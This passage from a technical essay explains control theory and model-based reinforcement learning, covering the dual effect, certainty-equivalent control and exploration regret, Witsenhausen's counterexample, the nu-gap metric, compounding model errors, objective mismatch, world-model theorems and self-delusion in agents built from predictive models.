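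A sensor with a fixed part can also fail, because the standard control may happen to make C₀ + C₁u exactly zero, which switches the sensor off. Sattar and colleagues proved that, in a two-step problem with low enough sensor noise, this control is then a local maximum of the total cost. Moving slightly in either direction would do better, and there are two optimal controls, one on each side. In their simulations, the standard controller was optimal when its control was far from the value that switches the sensor off. The damage from ignoring a dual effect can therefore range from nothing to a complete loss of information within one family of problems.

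### What ignoring the dual effect costs

Researchers usually measure the loss caused by having to learn as regret, the total extra loss compared with a controller that knew the system from the start. An operator who knew θ in the water-release problem would lose nothing, so the totals of 10 and 6 are regrets. The average daily loss from ignorance stays constant if regret grows in proportion to time, but shrinks towards zero if regret grows only with the square root of time.

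For linear systems with quadratic costs, ignoring uncertainty about the system often raises the cost only slightly. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) analyses a controller that estimates the system from data and then treats the estimate as exact. The paper proves that, when the error in the estimated parameters is small enough, the extra cost grows with the square of that error. This is because the cost is flat around the optimal controller, so a small deviation adds little to it.

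The reservoir from the LQG example shows the effect. Let the operator see the water level perfectly but overestimate the gate's strength, which is really 1:

| Estimated gate strength | Controller gain | Average daily cost | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.618 | 1.618 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.591 | 1.620 | 0.14% |
| 1.2 | 0.566 | 1.627 | 0.54% |
| 1.4 | 0.521 | 1.650 | 2.0% |

Doubling the error roughly quadruples the extra cost. Since the error of an estimate from n samples typically shrinks like 1/√n, the extra cost shrinks like 1/n.

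The guarantee fails when the error is large enough to make the loop unstable, for example when the gate is more than about three times as strong as estimated. Mania and colleagues compare their certainty-equivalent controller with an earlier one designed to guard against model error. The guarded controller's shortfall from optimal performance grows in proportion to the error, so it does worse than certainty equivalence when errors are small, but it remains safe at error sizes where certainty equivalence has no guarantee. An agent should therefore trust its model fully only once the model is fairly good.

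Getting to that point while controlling the system still takes some exploration. Suppose tomorrow's level x′ is ax + bu plus inflow w, with a and b unknown, and the operator always sets u = −0.618x. If a = 1 and b = 1, the level follows x′ = 0.382x + w. If a = 1.309 and b = 1.5, it follows the same equation. The two reservoirs therefore can't be distinguished using data from this policy, however much is collected, although the best gain for the second is 0.683. A forecaster trained on these data could perfectly predict the level under the current policy without having learned how the gate affects it.

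Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, used this ambiguity to prove that any controller's worst-case regret over T steps must grow at least as fast as √T. They also proved that this rate is achieved by a simple method in which the controller acts on its current estimate, adds random noise to its actions, and periodically re-estimates the system. Apart from logarithmic factors, the method's regret also has the best possible dependence on the number of states and controls. A certainty-equivalent controller therefore can't ignore the dual effect entirely, but it can deal with it by adding a little noise, without planning what to learn.

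This works partly because random inflows disturb the reservoir every day, and the operator can learn a lot from how it responds without running experiments. Deliberate noise is needed only for the combinations of parameters that the operator can't estimate under the current policy. Simchowitz and Foster show that estimates of the other combinations improve much faster.

A similar method is exactly optimal in some worst-case problems, where an opponent chooses both the disturbances and the unknown parameters. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derived an explicit solution for systems with one control whose effect is unknown. The optimal controller adds randomness while it has too little data, then becomes a deterministic certainty-equivalent controller. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) found the same pattern for a class of systems whose controls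 act directly on every state.

Mistakes are harder to correct in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. Suppose one option always pays 0.5 and another pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. A greedy agent tries the uncertain option once, then keeps choosing it as long as its average payoff so far is at least 0.5. The first try has a 30% chance of paying nothing, in which case the agent never tries that option again. The agent can also abandon the option later, for example after a payoff of 1 followed by two of 0. Overall, it has a 3/7 chance, or about 43%, of permanently abandoning the better option, and it then loses an average of 0.2 per choice. Its expected regret therefore approaches about 0.09 per choice.

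*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies exactly when greedy choice succeeds in problems where the agent knows which sets of payoffs are possible. Roughly, the payoffs of an inferior option must be enough to show that it is inferior. Almost any reasonable algorithm succeeds when this condition holds, but when it fails, the greedy algorithm's regret grows in proportion to time.

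Random noise helps with bandits, though other methods work better, and it can be hopeless in problems that require a long sequence of correct actions. Suppose a corridor has 20 doors, each with two handles, and choosing the wrong handle at any door sends the agent back to the start. An agent that picks handles at random gets through about once in a million attempts. An agent has to plan its exploration in problems like this.

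Some linear systems are hard too. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, studied underactuated systems, which have fewer controls than states, so that the agent can reach some states only through others. Their simplest example has two states:

x₁′ = x₁ + αx₂ + w₁,  x₂′ = u + w₂

The control affects x₁ only through x₂, so the agent has to know whether α is positive or negative. The number of samples needed to find out grows roughly as 1/α² as α approaches zero. In longer chains of states, the control's influence can weaken at every link. Tsiamis and colleagues proved that the amount of data needed to find any stabilizing controller can then grow exponentially with the number of states. The constant in front of √T in the regret can grow exponentially too, so the regret can be large even when its growth rate in T is optimal. The difficulty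 is at most exponential in the number of steps a control needs to reach every state, so systems in which that number is small remain easy.

Some of these systems are simply hard to model. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) proved that identifying certain linear systems takes either exponentially many samples or exponentially large control inputs. But *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) constructed systems that can be easy to identify, because noise disturbs every part of them, yet still take exponentially many samples to stabilize.

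The two-state example suggests how this can happen. If α is 0.001 and the agent estimates it as −0.001, its forecasts of x₁ are off by 0.002x₂, which is tiny compared with noise of size 1. But a controller that relies on the estimate pushes x₁ in the wrong direction every time. This is more troubling than the need for exploration, because a standard test of forecasting accuracy would barely detect the error.

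### Two controllers with different information

In all these problems, a single controller remembers everything it has observed and done. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen showed that separation can fail when this condition doesn't hold, even if the model is known, the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian.

His problem can be restated using a reservoir with two operators. The morning operator sees exactly how far the water level is from its target, a Gaussian quantity with mean 0 and variance 80, and loses 0.01 points per squared unit of movement when changing it. The evening operator can change the level without penalty but has only a gauge with error variance 1. The pair lose one point per squared unit of deviation that remains at the end of the day. They can agree on rules beforehand but can't communicate during the day.

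With linear rules, the morning operator does best by removing almost all of the deviation, for a total expected cost of 0.792. Under a nonlinear rule given by Başar, which has an expected cost of 0.331, the morning operator moves the water to about 5 units above the target if it starts above and about 5 below if it starts below. The gap between these two levels is ten times the gauge's typical error, so the evening operator can almost always tell which level the water is at and cancel the deviation. Moving the water to 7.1 units above or below the target, its average starting distance, would lower the expected cost further to about 0.29.

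The morning operator's action therefore also conveys information to the evening operator through the water level. What the evening operator should infer from a gauge reading depends on the morning operator's rule, and the best morning rule depends on how the evening operator will interpret readings. The two operators therefore can't design the estimator and the controller separately. Split information alone isn't enough to cause this. Başar shows that linear rules are optimal for a related problem with the same information, in which the cost has no term that multiplies the two operators' decisions together.

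*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) identifies exactly when linear rules are optimal, which had been unknown for decades. They are always optimal if the standard deviation of the starting level is at most half that of the gauge's error. Above that, they are optimal only if the penalty for morning moves is large enough. In the example with variance 80, the penalty would have to rise from 0.01 to about 3.98 points per squared unit.

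Lu and Li also proved that below the boundary no optimal morning rule has a "tame" formula. Tame functions are a broad class that includes everything definable with polynomial equations and inequalities. A bounded tame function eventually stops oscillating, but under an optimal rule the ratio of the new level to the old one never settles as the starting level grows. Simple approximations may still perform almost as well as an optimal rule. Earlier researchers had found strategies that perform within a constant factor of the optimum for every version of the problem.

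Başar points out that the two operators could equally be one agent that acts twice and forgets its first observation. If that agent could remember, this would be an ordinary LQG problem. The agent would leave the water alone in the morning, recall the exact level in the evening, and cancel the deviation without penalty.

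## What a model must get right to be useful for control

In the two-state system that Tsiamis and colleagues studied, an error too small to show up in a forecasting test made the controller push the wrong way. A model that forecasts badly can also be a good basis for control. Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* gives a pair of systems for each case. *Control Theory Tutorial* (Frank, 2018) uses these pairs to show that open-loop responses alone are not enough to judge how systems will behave under feedback.

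### Similar forecasts, different loops

Engineers describe a linear system by its transfer function, a formula in a variable s that encodes how the output y responds to the input u. The two pairs share one member, so there are three systems:

- The plain system, 100/(s + 1), follows dy/dt = −y + 100u.
- The lagged system, 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²), is the same except that the input passes through two lags of 0.025 seconds each.
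- The runaway system, 100/(s − 1), follows dy/dt = y + 100u, so its output grows by itself.

Suppose an engineer holds the input at 1. The outputs of the plain and lagged systems both climb towards 100 and never differ by more than about 4.5. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a documentation page for a control-engineering library, adds a little measurement noise to the plain system's response and notes that it would then be very hard to tell which of the two systems produced the data. The runaway system's output, by contrast, passes 600 within two seconds and keeps growing.

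Let a controller set the input to u = r − y, where r is the target. The plain system becomes dy/dt = −101y + 100r, and the runaway system becomes dy/dt = −99y + 100r. These two systems now behave almost the same. The lagged system oscillates about seven times a second, with swings that double in size roughly every half second.

| System | Output after 1 second, input held at 1 | Output under feedback, target of 1 |
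| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 63 | settles at 0.990 |
| Lagged | 61 | oscillates ever more widely |
| Runaway | 172 | settles at 1.010 |

With a fixed input, the plain system takes about a second to respond, so the two lags, which together delay the input by about a twentieth of a second, hardly matter. Feedback cuts the response time to about a hundredth of a second, so a correction that arrives a twentieth of a second late responds to an error that has already changed. In the runaway system with a fixed input, the sign of the y term determines whether the output settles or grows without limit. Feedback adds −100y, which is so much larger than the original term that its sign hardly matters.

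Which errors matter therefore depends on the controller. JuliaControl points out that the lagged system behaves well at a fifth of the full feedback strength, and it stays stable up to about 84%. An engineer needs to model the lags only when planning to use strong feedback. FBSwiki's *Robust Performance*, the textbook's companion page, calls omissions like these unmodelled dynamics and distinguishes them from wrong values of known parameters.

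Control engineers have a measure of distance between systems that takes feedback into account, called the ν-gap or Vinnicombe metric. For systems with one input and one output, it is the largest value, over all frequencies, of

|P₁ − P₂| / ( √(1 + |P₁|²) · √(1 + |P₂|²) )

provided that a technical condition on stability holds, and otherwise it is 1. The denominator makes a difference count for less where both systems respond strongly, which is where feedback can swamp it. At zero frequency the plain and runaway systems have the values 100 and −100, so the formula gives 200/10,001, or 0.02. JuliaControl reports 0.02 as the gap for this pair, and 0.89 for the plain and lagged systems. A standard measure that ignores feedback, the H∞ norm of the difference between two systems, ranks the pairs the other way round. When the difference is stable, the norm is its largest size at any frequency, which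 is 4.8 for plain and lagged. Engineers define the norm as infinite when the difference is unstable, as it is for plain and runaway.

*Robust Control, H∞, ν and Glover-McFarlane*, a set of lecture slides by Bernharsson and Åström, states a theorem about the ν-gap. A controller has a stability margin between 0 and 1 on the system it was designed for, and it will also stabilize any system whose ν-gap from that one is smaller than the margin. The controller u = r − y has a margin of about 0.71 on the plain system, so the theorem guarantees that it will stabilize the runaway system but does not guarantee the same for the lagged one.

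It is tempting to treat a model's errors as extra noise and plan for a noisier world. Bernharsson and Åström reject this as a general solution, because outside disturbances can't make a stable loop unstable and a wrong model can. They give an example, credited to Skogestad, of a distillation column with two inputs and two outputs. Once the column has settled, its model is

y₁ = 0.878u₁ − 0.864u₂,  y₂ = 1.082u₁ − 1.096u₂

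If the operator raises both inputs by 1, their effects almost cancel, and the outputs change by only 0.014 and −0.014. To raise y₁ by 1 and lower y₂ by 1, a controller that relies on the model therefore has to raise both inputs by about 71. If one valve then delivers 20% more than the controller commands and the other 20% less, the outputs move toward changes of about 26 and 30 instead of 1 and −1. In the slides, a loop designed to approach its target smoothly overshoots by 500%. The same model's forecasts would have been wrong by only 20% if operators had always moved one input at a time.

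### How one-step errors add up

Engineers usually train a world model to predict one step ahead, and a planner chains its predictions together. Suppose that at every step the model puts at most 1% of the probability in the wrong place, and that each step's reward is between 0 and 1. The present state is known, so the first reward has no error. After t steps at most t% of the probability is misplaced, and the expected reward at that point is off by at most 0.01t. Over a plan of H steps, the error in the plan's total value is at most

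0.01 × (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = 0.01 × H(H − 1)/2

This is 0.45 for a plan of 10 steps and 49.5 for a plan of 100.

Real errors can come close to this. Suppose a pump earns one point an hour and has a 1% chance each hour of breaking permanently. A model that leaves out breakdowns predicts 10 points over 10 hours, when the average is 9.56, and 100 points over 100 hours, when the average is 63.4.

The effects of some errors fade because the system or the controller corrects them. In the reservoir example, an operator who sees the level and uses the optimal rule shrinks any deviation to 38% of its size each day. If the forecast of each day's change is always 0.01 too low, the deviation settles at about 0.016. Without feedback, it would reach 1 after 100 days. The quadratic bound is much too pessimistic in such cases, though it is a fair guide where mistakes are permanent.

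Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for agents that discount future rewards by a factor γ per step. If no reward is larger than R, the gap between a policy's value in the model and its value in reality is at most

√2 · γR / (1 − γ)² · ( √ε₁ + 2√ε₂ )

Here ε₁ is the model's average forecasting error on the data, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (how much worse the forecasts are than perfect ones, in nats), and ε₂ bounds how far the new policy's action probabilities diverge from those of the policy that collected the data.

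The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as the length of the plan, so the bound again grows with its square. For an excellent model with ε₁ = 0.0001, rewards between 0 and 1, and an unchanged policy, the value is off by at most 1.3 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.99, the bound is 140, which guarantees nothing because the error can't exceed 100 anyway.

The ε₂ term causes a more basic difficulty. The model's accuracy is known only for situations the old policy led to, but the purpose of planning is usually to find a better policy. As the planner departs further from past behaviour, the model's past accuracy guarantees less about its new forecasts.

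### Why planners find a model's mistakes

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value. That value can be high either because the plan is good or because the model overestimates it.

Suppose several plans are equally good and the model's estimate of each has an independent Gaussian error with mean zero. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest one overstates its plan's value by an average of 1.5 standard deviations when there are 10 plans and 3.2 when there are 1,000. If every plan is worth 50 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 4, a planner that compares 1,000 plans will choose one with an estimated value of about 63.

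This would be harmless if it only led to disappointment, because the plans in the example really are equally good. It does damage when the model knows some plans better than others. Add one more plan that the model values exactly, and let it be better than all the rest by two standard deviations of their error:

| Poorly modelled plans in the comparison | Average overrating of the best-looking one, in standard deviations | Chance that the planner picks the better plan |
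| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 79% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | about 1 in 10 billion |

Every row uses the same forecaster, and only the amount of search changes. Planning more thoroughly with an imperfect model can therefore produce worse plans. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes the same danger in learned agents, which may head for the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. It also describes the reverse, where a model with large errors yields a good policy because the policy never visits the states where the model is wrong.

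The table exaggerates the problem somewhat, because similar plans tend to share their errors and 1,000 plans may amount to only a few dozen independent ones. In principle, the problem also disappears if each estimate is a correct Bayesian average over everything the data leave uncertain. The highest estimate is then as trustworthy as any other, because estimates based on little evidence have already been pulled towards what one would expect in advance. Wei and colleagues note that, from this Bayesian point of view, learning from single steps is optimal. But the planner must then carry its uncertainty about the model through the whole plan, which generally takes too much computation. Engineers usually train a single best-guess model instead, which lacks this protection.

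### Likelihood and reward in experiments

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how closely a model's predictive accuracy is related to the reward earned by an agent that uses it. They used the term "objective mismatch" for training a model to predict well and then judging the agent by its reward. They trained 1,000 models on a standard simulation of balancing a pole on a moving cart and 2,400 on one of making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. They scored each model by the likelihood it assigned to recorded transitions, then had a planner use it.

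When the recordings came from expert runs, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. The relationship weakened as the recordings covered more of the possible states, with no clear trend when they covered the whole range. In another experiment on the cart, reward reached its maximum of about 180 while the forecasts were still improving. Wei and colleagues mention later studies in which extra accuracy also brought diminishing returns. Similarly, a reservoir operator who overestimated the gate's strength by 10% lost only 0.14%.

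In a more direct experiment, Lambert and colleagues started with a good cart model, which earned a reward of 176, and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned controls looked much as before except for a short stretch where a small change in the predictions led to a different action. Because the changes were found by deliberate search, the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way. It does show that models with nearly the same likelihood can differ greatly in how well they control the cart.

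Lambert and colleagues also tried a remedy, giving training examples more weight the closer they lay to an expert's path. The agent then needed less data to learn the cart task. But when they restricted the training data to points very near that path, performance dropped, because the planner's search strayed to areas where the model was no use. The method also needs an expert's path, so it can't help an agent that is still looking for one.

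In a smaller test, they kept the learned cart models and changed the goal. The training task was to keep the cart near the centre. Without retraining, the planner could also hold the cart at nearby positions, but it did worse the further the target was from the positions in the data. This partly supports premise 4, that a goal can be attached from outside.

These were small simulated tasks, and the networks were modest even for 2020. The cause of the mismatch doesn't depend on size, though, because likelihood counts every recorded transition equally, while some transitions affect reward more than others. Lambert and colleagues found that simply scoring likelihood over whole runs, rather than on shuffled single steps, made it track reward more closely. Wei and colleagues see the same problem in self-driving cars, where one team often builds the module that forecasts traffic and another builds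 the controller. Modules that pass their own tests can still fail when combined.

### A model for one goal

By 2023, Wei and colleagues could find 46 papers that tried to make models more useful for decisions. The largest group relied on value equivalence, which requires a model to agree with reality only about value. Let V(s′) be the total reward the agent can expect from state s′ onwards. The model M̂ has to satisfy

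Σ M̂(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) = Σ M(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

for every state s and action a, where M is the true system and the sums run over all next states s′.

Suppose that under some gate setting tomorrow's water level will be 38 metres with probability 30%, 40 metres with 40%, and 42 metres, where the dam overflows, with 30%. A model that predicts 40 metres with probability 70% and 42 metres with 30% gets the worst possible likelihood score the first time the level is 38 metres, because it gave that level zero probability. Its predictions still lead to exactly the right value for a flood authority that cares only about overflow tomorrow, since the predicted chance of overflow is correct. They would mislead an irrigation company that earns money for every metre, because the model's average level is 40.6 metres and the true average is 40.

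Value equivalence can make learning much easier, since a model can ignore whatever doesn't affect the goal. The game-playing system MuZero, for instance, learns a model that predicts rewards and values without having to predict what the board will look like. But a state's value depends on how well the agent will act later, which the planner is supposed to determine. An agent therefore usually has to learn its model and its value estimates together, and the model is tied to the goal it was trained for.

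Eysenbach and colleagues tied the model and the policy together even more closely by training both to maximize the same quantity, a lower bound on the logarithm of the reward the policy would earn in reality. The bound includes a penalty for predicted transitions that would be unlikely in the real system. They estimated this penalty with a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones, and the bound is guaranteed only if that classifier is perfect. A practical version, which departed from the theory in places, performed about as well as earlier methods and better on some tasks where exploration was hard.

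The best model by this standard is inaccurate by design, and its probabilities would badly mislead anyone who used them as a forecast. It multiplies the true probability of each course of events by the reward it brings, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two outcomes are equally likely and bring rewards of 1 and 3, the model gives them probabilities of 25% and 75%. In this simple case, the penalty exactly cancels the exaggeration, so the agent still values the gamble correctly. In harder problems, the model's optimism can speed up exploration.

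### A model for many goals

An agent that must be ready for any goal needs a model with the true transition probabilities. In a system with 20 states, a model has 19 free numbers for each state and action, because the probabilities of moving to each of the 20 states must add up to 1. A single goal supplies only one equation for those 19 numbers, so many false models work perfectly well for that goal. Nineteen goals with sufficiently different values supply 19 equations, which only the true probabilities satisfy.

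To get such a model, an agent needs data from everywhere it might later have to go. In reward-free exploration, the agent first explores without a goal, trying to reach every state and test every action there, and receives its goals only afterwards. This is sufficient because, by the error bound, a model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability in every state the agent can reach predicts the value of every 10-step plan to within 0.45, whatever the rewards. The plan with the highest predicted value is then worth at most 0.9 less than the best plan. This is true however many plans the planner compares, so thorough search is no longer dangerous. The agent can leave out states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, since they hardly affect any plan's value.

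A model that has to be ready for everything takes more data to learn. Suppose an agent is learning the consequences of one action in one of the 20 states. To estimate the average of a single quantity between 0 and 1 with a typical error of 0.01, it needs at most about 1,600 tries. To learn the whole distribution with typically 1% of the probability misplaced, it may need about 30,000 tries, or 19 times as many. The agent must also reach the state once for each try, which can require careful planning, as in the corridor where one wrong door handle sends it back to the start.

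Control engineers have long fitted a model of a system before designing a controller for it. Lambert and colleagues point out that this approach assumes test inputs that cover every situation and practically unlimited data. An agent that learns while pursuing one task instead collects most of its data in situations relevant to that task, so its model can become specialized to the task even if nobody intended it.

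### What a competent agent must know

Results on exploration show that an accurate model is enough for many goals. The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that it is also necessary, because the transition probabilities can be worked out from the policy of an agent that is good at enough goals. The proof assumes that the environment is finite and fully observed, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and never chooses at random.

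In the proof, the agent chooses between two tasks. Suppose a sluice jams 35% of the times the agent opens it, and the agent can always free it again. The agent's goal is to open the sluice 20 times, and either raise a red flag first and have at most k jams, or raise a blue flag first and have more than k. The probability of at most 6 jams is 42%, and the probability of at most 7 is 60%. The best agent therefore raises the blue flag when k is 6 or less and the red flag when k is 7 or more. An observer who knows nothing about the sluice can set this goal for each k, see the flag change at 7, and estimate the probability of a jam as 7/20, or 35%. An imperfect agent may switch flags at a slightly lower or higher k, but longer tasks reduce the resulting error.

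The goals in the proof are forecasting questions presented as tasks, so an agent unsurprisingly has to forecast well to succeed at them. The theorem is still informative because the questions are simple and, for each transition, the agent has to be competent at only about n such goals out of an enormous number.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. They built a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered model would be accurate. Even so, the model's average error was low and shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the length of the longest tasks at which the agent did well on average.

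The theorem leaves an important gap for rare events. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and an agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible one on chains of 501 sub-goals. The theorem's error bound for that probability is about 0.002, twice the probability, so the agent could treat the dam as perfectly safe and still meet the theorem's standard of competence.

If an agent is short-sighted, meaning that it must meet its goals immediately after its first action, it may be impossible to infer anything about the transition probabilities from its policy, even if that policy is perfect. As a rough analogy, an operator who only has to choose the safest gate setting for tomorrow needs to know which setting that is, but not whether the risks are 1% and 20% or 10% and 11%. Longer chains of goals force the agent to compare many combinations of the probabilities, and the probabilities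 can be worked out from those comparisons.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may now act at random, provided it succeeds more than half as often as the best possible agent. Below that level, it could choose at random between the two tasks in every question, and its choices would reveal nothing. The recovered model is somewhat less accurate. For the agent with 501 sub-goals, the error margin on a fifty-fifty transition grows from about 0.03 to about 0.05.

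The agent also no longer has to see the full state, but this extends the result to hidden variables such as snowpack only in a weak sense, because the goals still refer to the true hidden states. An agent could therefore succeed without ever finding out that it had. In the proof, the best strategy is to make one informed choice at the start and then move at random until the task is resolved. That works even for an agent whose observations are always the same, because the goals don't reward speed. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The result does fail if the goals are about what the agent observes, since an agent that always observes the same thing can then be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world.

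According to Richens and colleagues, the older good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state in the same way. This is much weaker than the claim the theorem is reputed to prove, that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Conant and Ashby interpret the fixed response as a model, but the response can be the same in every state. If leaving a drain open always keeps a pond at the right level, the rule "leave the drain open" counts as a model of the pond, although nobody could use it to predict anything.

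Under Leonard Savage's theorem in decision theory, an agent whose choices are consistent enough acts as if it had beliefs and preferences, but those beliefs can be false. Richens and colleagues can recover true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment.

### Why the theorem does not run backwards

The theorem shows that every capable agent contains a world model, in the sense that the agent's policy determines one. It doesn't show how the agent chooses its actions. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the model exists, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The theorem therefore doesn't support the conclusion that a world model is most of what an agent is.

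A perfect model determines the best policy for every goal, so the two are equivalent in information, but deriving one from the other takes different amounts of work. Getting the model from the policy takes a list of questions and some counting, while getting the policy from the model means solving a planning problem for each goal. The rules of chess are a perfect model of the game and fit on a few pages, but knowing them doesn't make anyone a strong player. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model, and possibly much harder.

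The theorem also doesn't establish whether the agent could cope if the environment changed. Suppose the temperature and the amount of algae in a reservoir change together from one day to the next. An agent can be optimal for every goal in that reservoir without knowing which of them drives the other, because the transition probabilities are the same either way. If someone started heating the water, the agent would need to know which drives which. In earlier work, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model, which is more than the theorem about goals requires.

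Under the theorem, the model in an agent is also a world model, which takes the agent's action as an input. A forecaster trained only on past reservoir levels lacks that input. Adding the recorded gate settings might not be enough, because operators may have opened the gate mostly when they expected rain.

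## Using predicted actions as actions

Suppose heavy rain falls on half of all days, and the dam's operators use the weather forecast to open the gate on exactly those days. Rain raises the water by 2 metres and an open gate lowers it by 1. In the records, the level rises by 1 metre when the gate is open and stays the same when it is shut. A forecaster trained on these records without the weather would be right to predict higher water after seeing the gate open. But if the operators left the gate open every day, the level would stay the same on average, and if they left it shut, the level would rise by an average of 1 metre a day.

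An action that the agent sets itself is an intervention, and it gives no evidence about the causes that usually produce such actions. Let a be the action, o the outcome and θ the hidden cause, which here is the weather:

seeing: P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ | a)

doing: P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ)

Both sums are over the possible values of θ and differ only in their last factor. Someone who sees the gate open should infer that rain is coming, unless they opened it themselves.

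A system that does whatever its forecaster expects a capable agent to do next doesn't need to predict what an action would cause, so it seems to avoid this problem. For example, a model that can predict a chess grandmaster's moves can also play chess. But each action the system takes becomes part of the history from which the forecaster predicts the next one, and the forecaster predicts as if an expert had produced that history.

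### Guesses that become evidence

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* uses a stock trader to illustrate the difficulty. A stock is equally likely to rise or fall, and an expert trader can tell which is about to happen. The expert buys before a rise, sells before a fall, and always makes a profit. A forecaster sees the trades and the profits, but not the information the expert acts on. It correctly predicts that the expert will buy half the time, sell half the time, and profit either way.

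If a system trades on these predictions, it buys or sells at random and makes a profit only half the time. After each trade, the forecaster still predicts a profit with certainty, because in its data the stock always rose after a purchase.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this a self-delusion. The model takes its own action as evidence of something it never observed. In the trading example only the prediction is wrong, but over several steps a delusion also affects the system's actions. Ortega and colleagues simulated a model that imitates an expert playing a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

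The model doesn't know which arm is best, so it starts with a probability of 20% for each. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is best should then fall to about 8%, but if the model treats the pull as the expert's, it rises to 33%. This is because the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 when it is the best arm, whereas a loss is only three times as likely when it isn't. Each losing pull of arm 3 therefore doubles its odds against any other arm.

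In one of the example runs, the model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20 and won five times. When Ortega and colleagues treated the model's own pulls as interventions, it settled on the best arm by the end of all three runs. This version explores without planning its exploration. At each step, it in effect picks a hypothesis about the best arm at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true.

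A language model can make the same mistake. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* describes a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it was, so the model then predicts text that would follow if Maxwell were the author.

There is some evidence that neural networks make the kind of inference that leads to delusions. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences produced by two simulated agents responding to each other. Each trained network contained a separate estimate of each agent's hidden state. When the researchers replaced one of these estimates with another, the network's predictions changed almost exactly as they should have.

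More recordings of the expert would not remove a delusion, because the forecaster already predicts the expert correctly. Ortega and colleagues describe a training method that does remove it. The model acts, and at each step an expert who can see the hidden information shows what they would have done. The model thus learns to predict the expert in situations that its own actions produced. But this method requires an expert throughout training. With recordings alone, an engineer has to make assumptions about what the expert knew, and Ortega and colleagues left open how to build those assumptions into the training.

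Delusions don't arise when the forecaster sees everything the expert relied on. The expert's action then adds no information about the situation, so the forecaster makes the same predictions whether it observes the action or takes it. A chess forecaster sees the whole board, as the grandmaster did, but even it can't see how good the player is. A forecaster trained on a doctor's prescriptions may lack what the doctor noticed while examining the patient. When something is hidden, delusions are still minor if later observations quickly reveal it.

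### Conditioning on success

A forecaster trained on players of all levels predicts average play. To get better play from it, an engineer can tell it the result in advance. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns from recorded episodes in which every step carries a label with the total reward that followed. To use it as an agent, the engineer enters a high reward as though it were already certain, and the system takes whatever action the model then predicts. In a game that one can only win or lose, Bayes' rule gives the probability of action a in situation s as

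p(a | s, win) ∝ p(a | s) · p(win | s, a)

The model therefore favours actions that often led to a win. Researchers call this general approach control as inference, because it calculates a conditional probability instead of searching for a plan.

The problem is the factor p(win | s, a), which is the success rate of the players in the data and so reflects any mistakes they made later in the game. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* calls the resulting failure predictor-policy incoherence and demonstrates it with a card game. The player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, but a player who starts with a diamond and later chooses a heart loses. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever the other two cards are.

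Suppose a forecaster has learned perfectly from players who choose at random. A player who opens with a diamond has a 1/4 chance of choosing two more, and so wins 1/4 of the time. A player who opens with a heart wins 1/2 of the time. Among winners, the share who opened with a diamond is

(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

An agent that follows the forecaster's predictions conditioned on winning therefore opens with a diamond in only a third of its games. When it does, it always chooses two more diamonds, because every winner in the data who opened with a diamond did. It wins all of those games and half of the rest, for a win rate of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. This is much better than the random players' 3/8, but an agent that always chose diamonds would win every game.

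The forecaster was correct, since exactly a third of the winners in its data opened with a diamond, and a million more random games would only confirm that figure.

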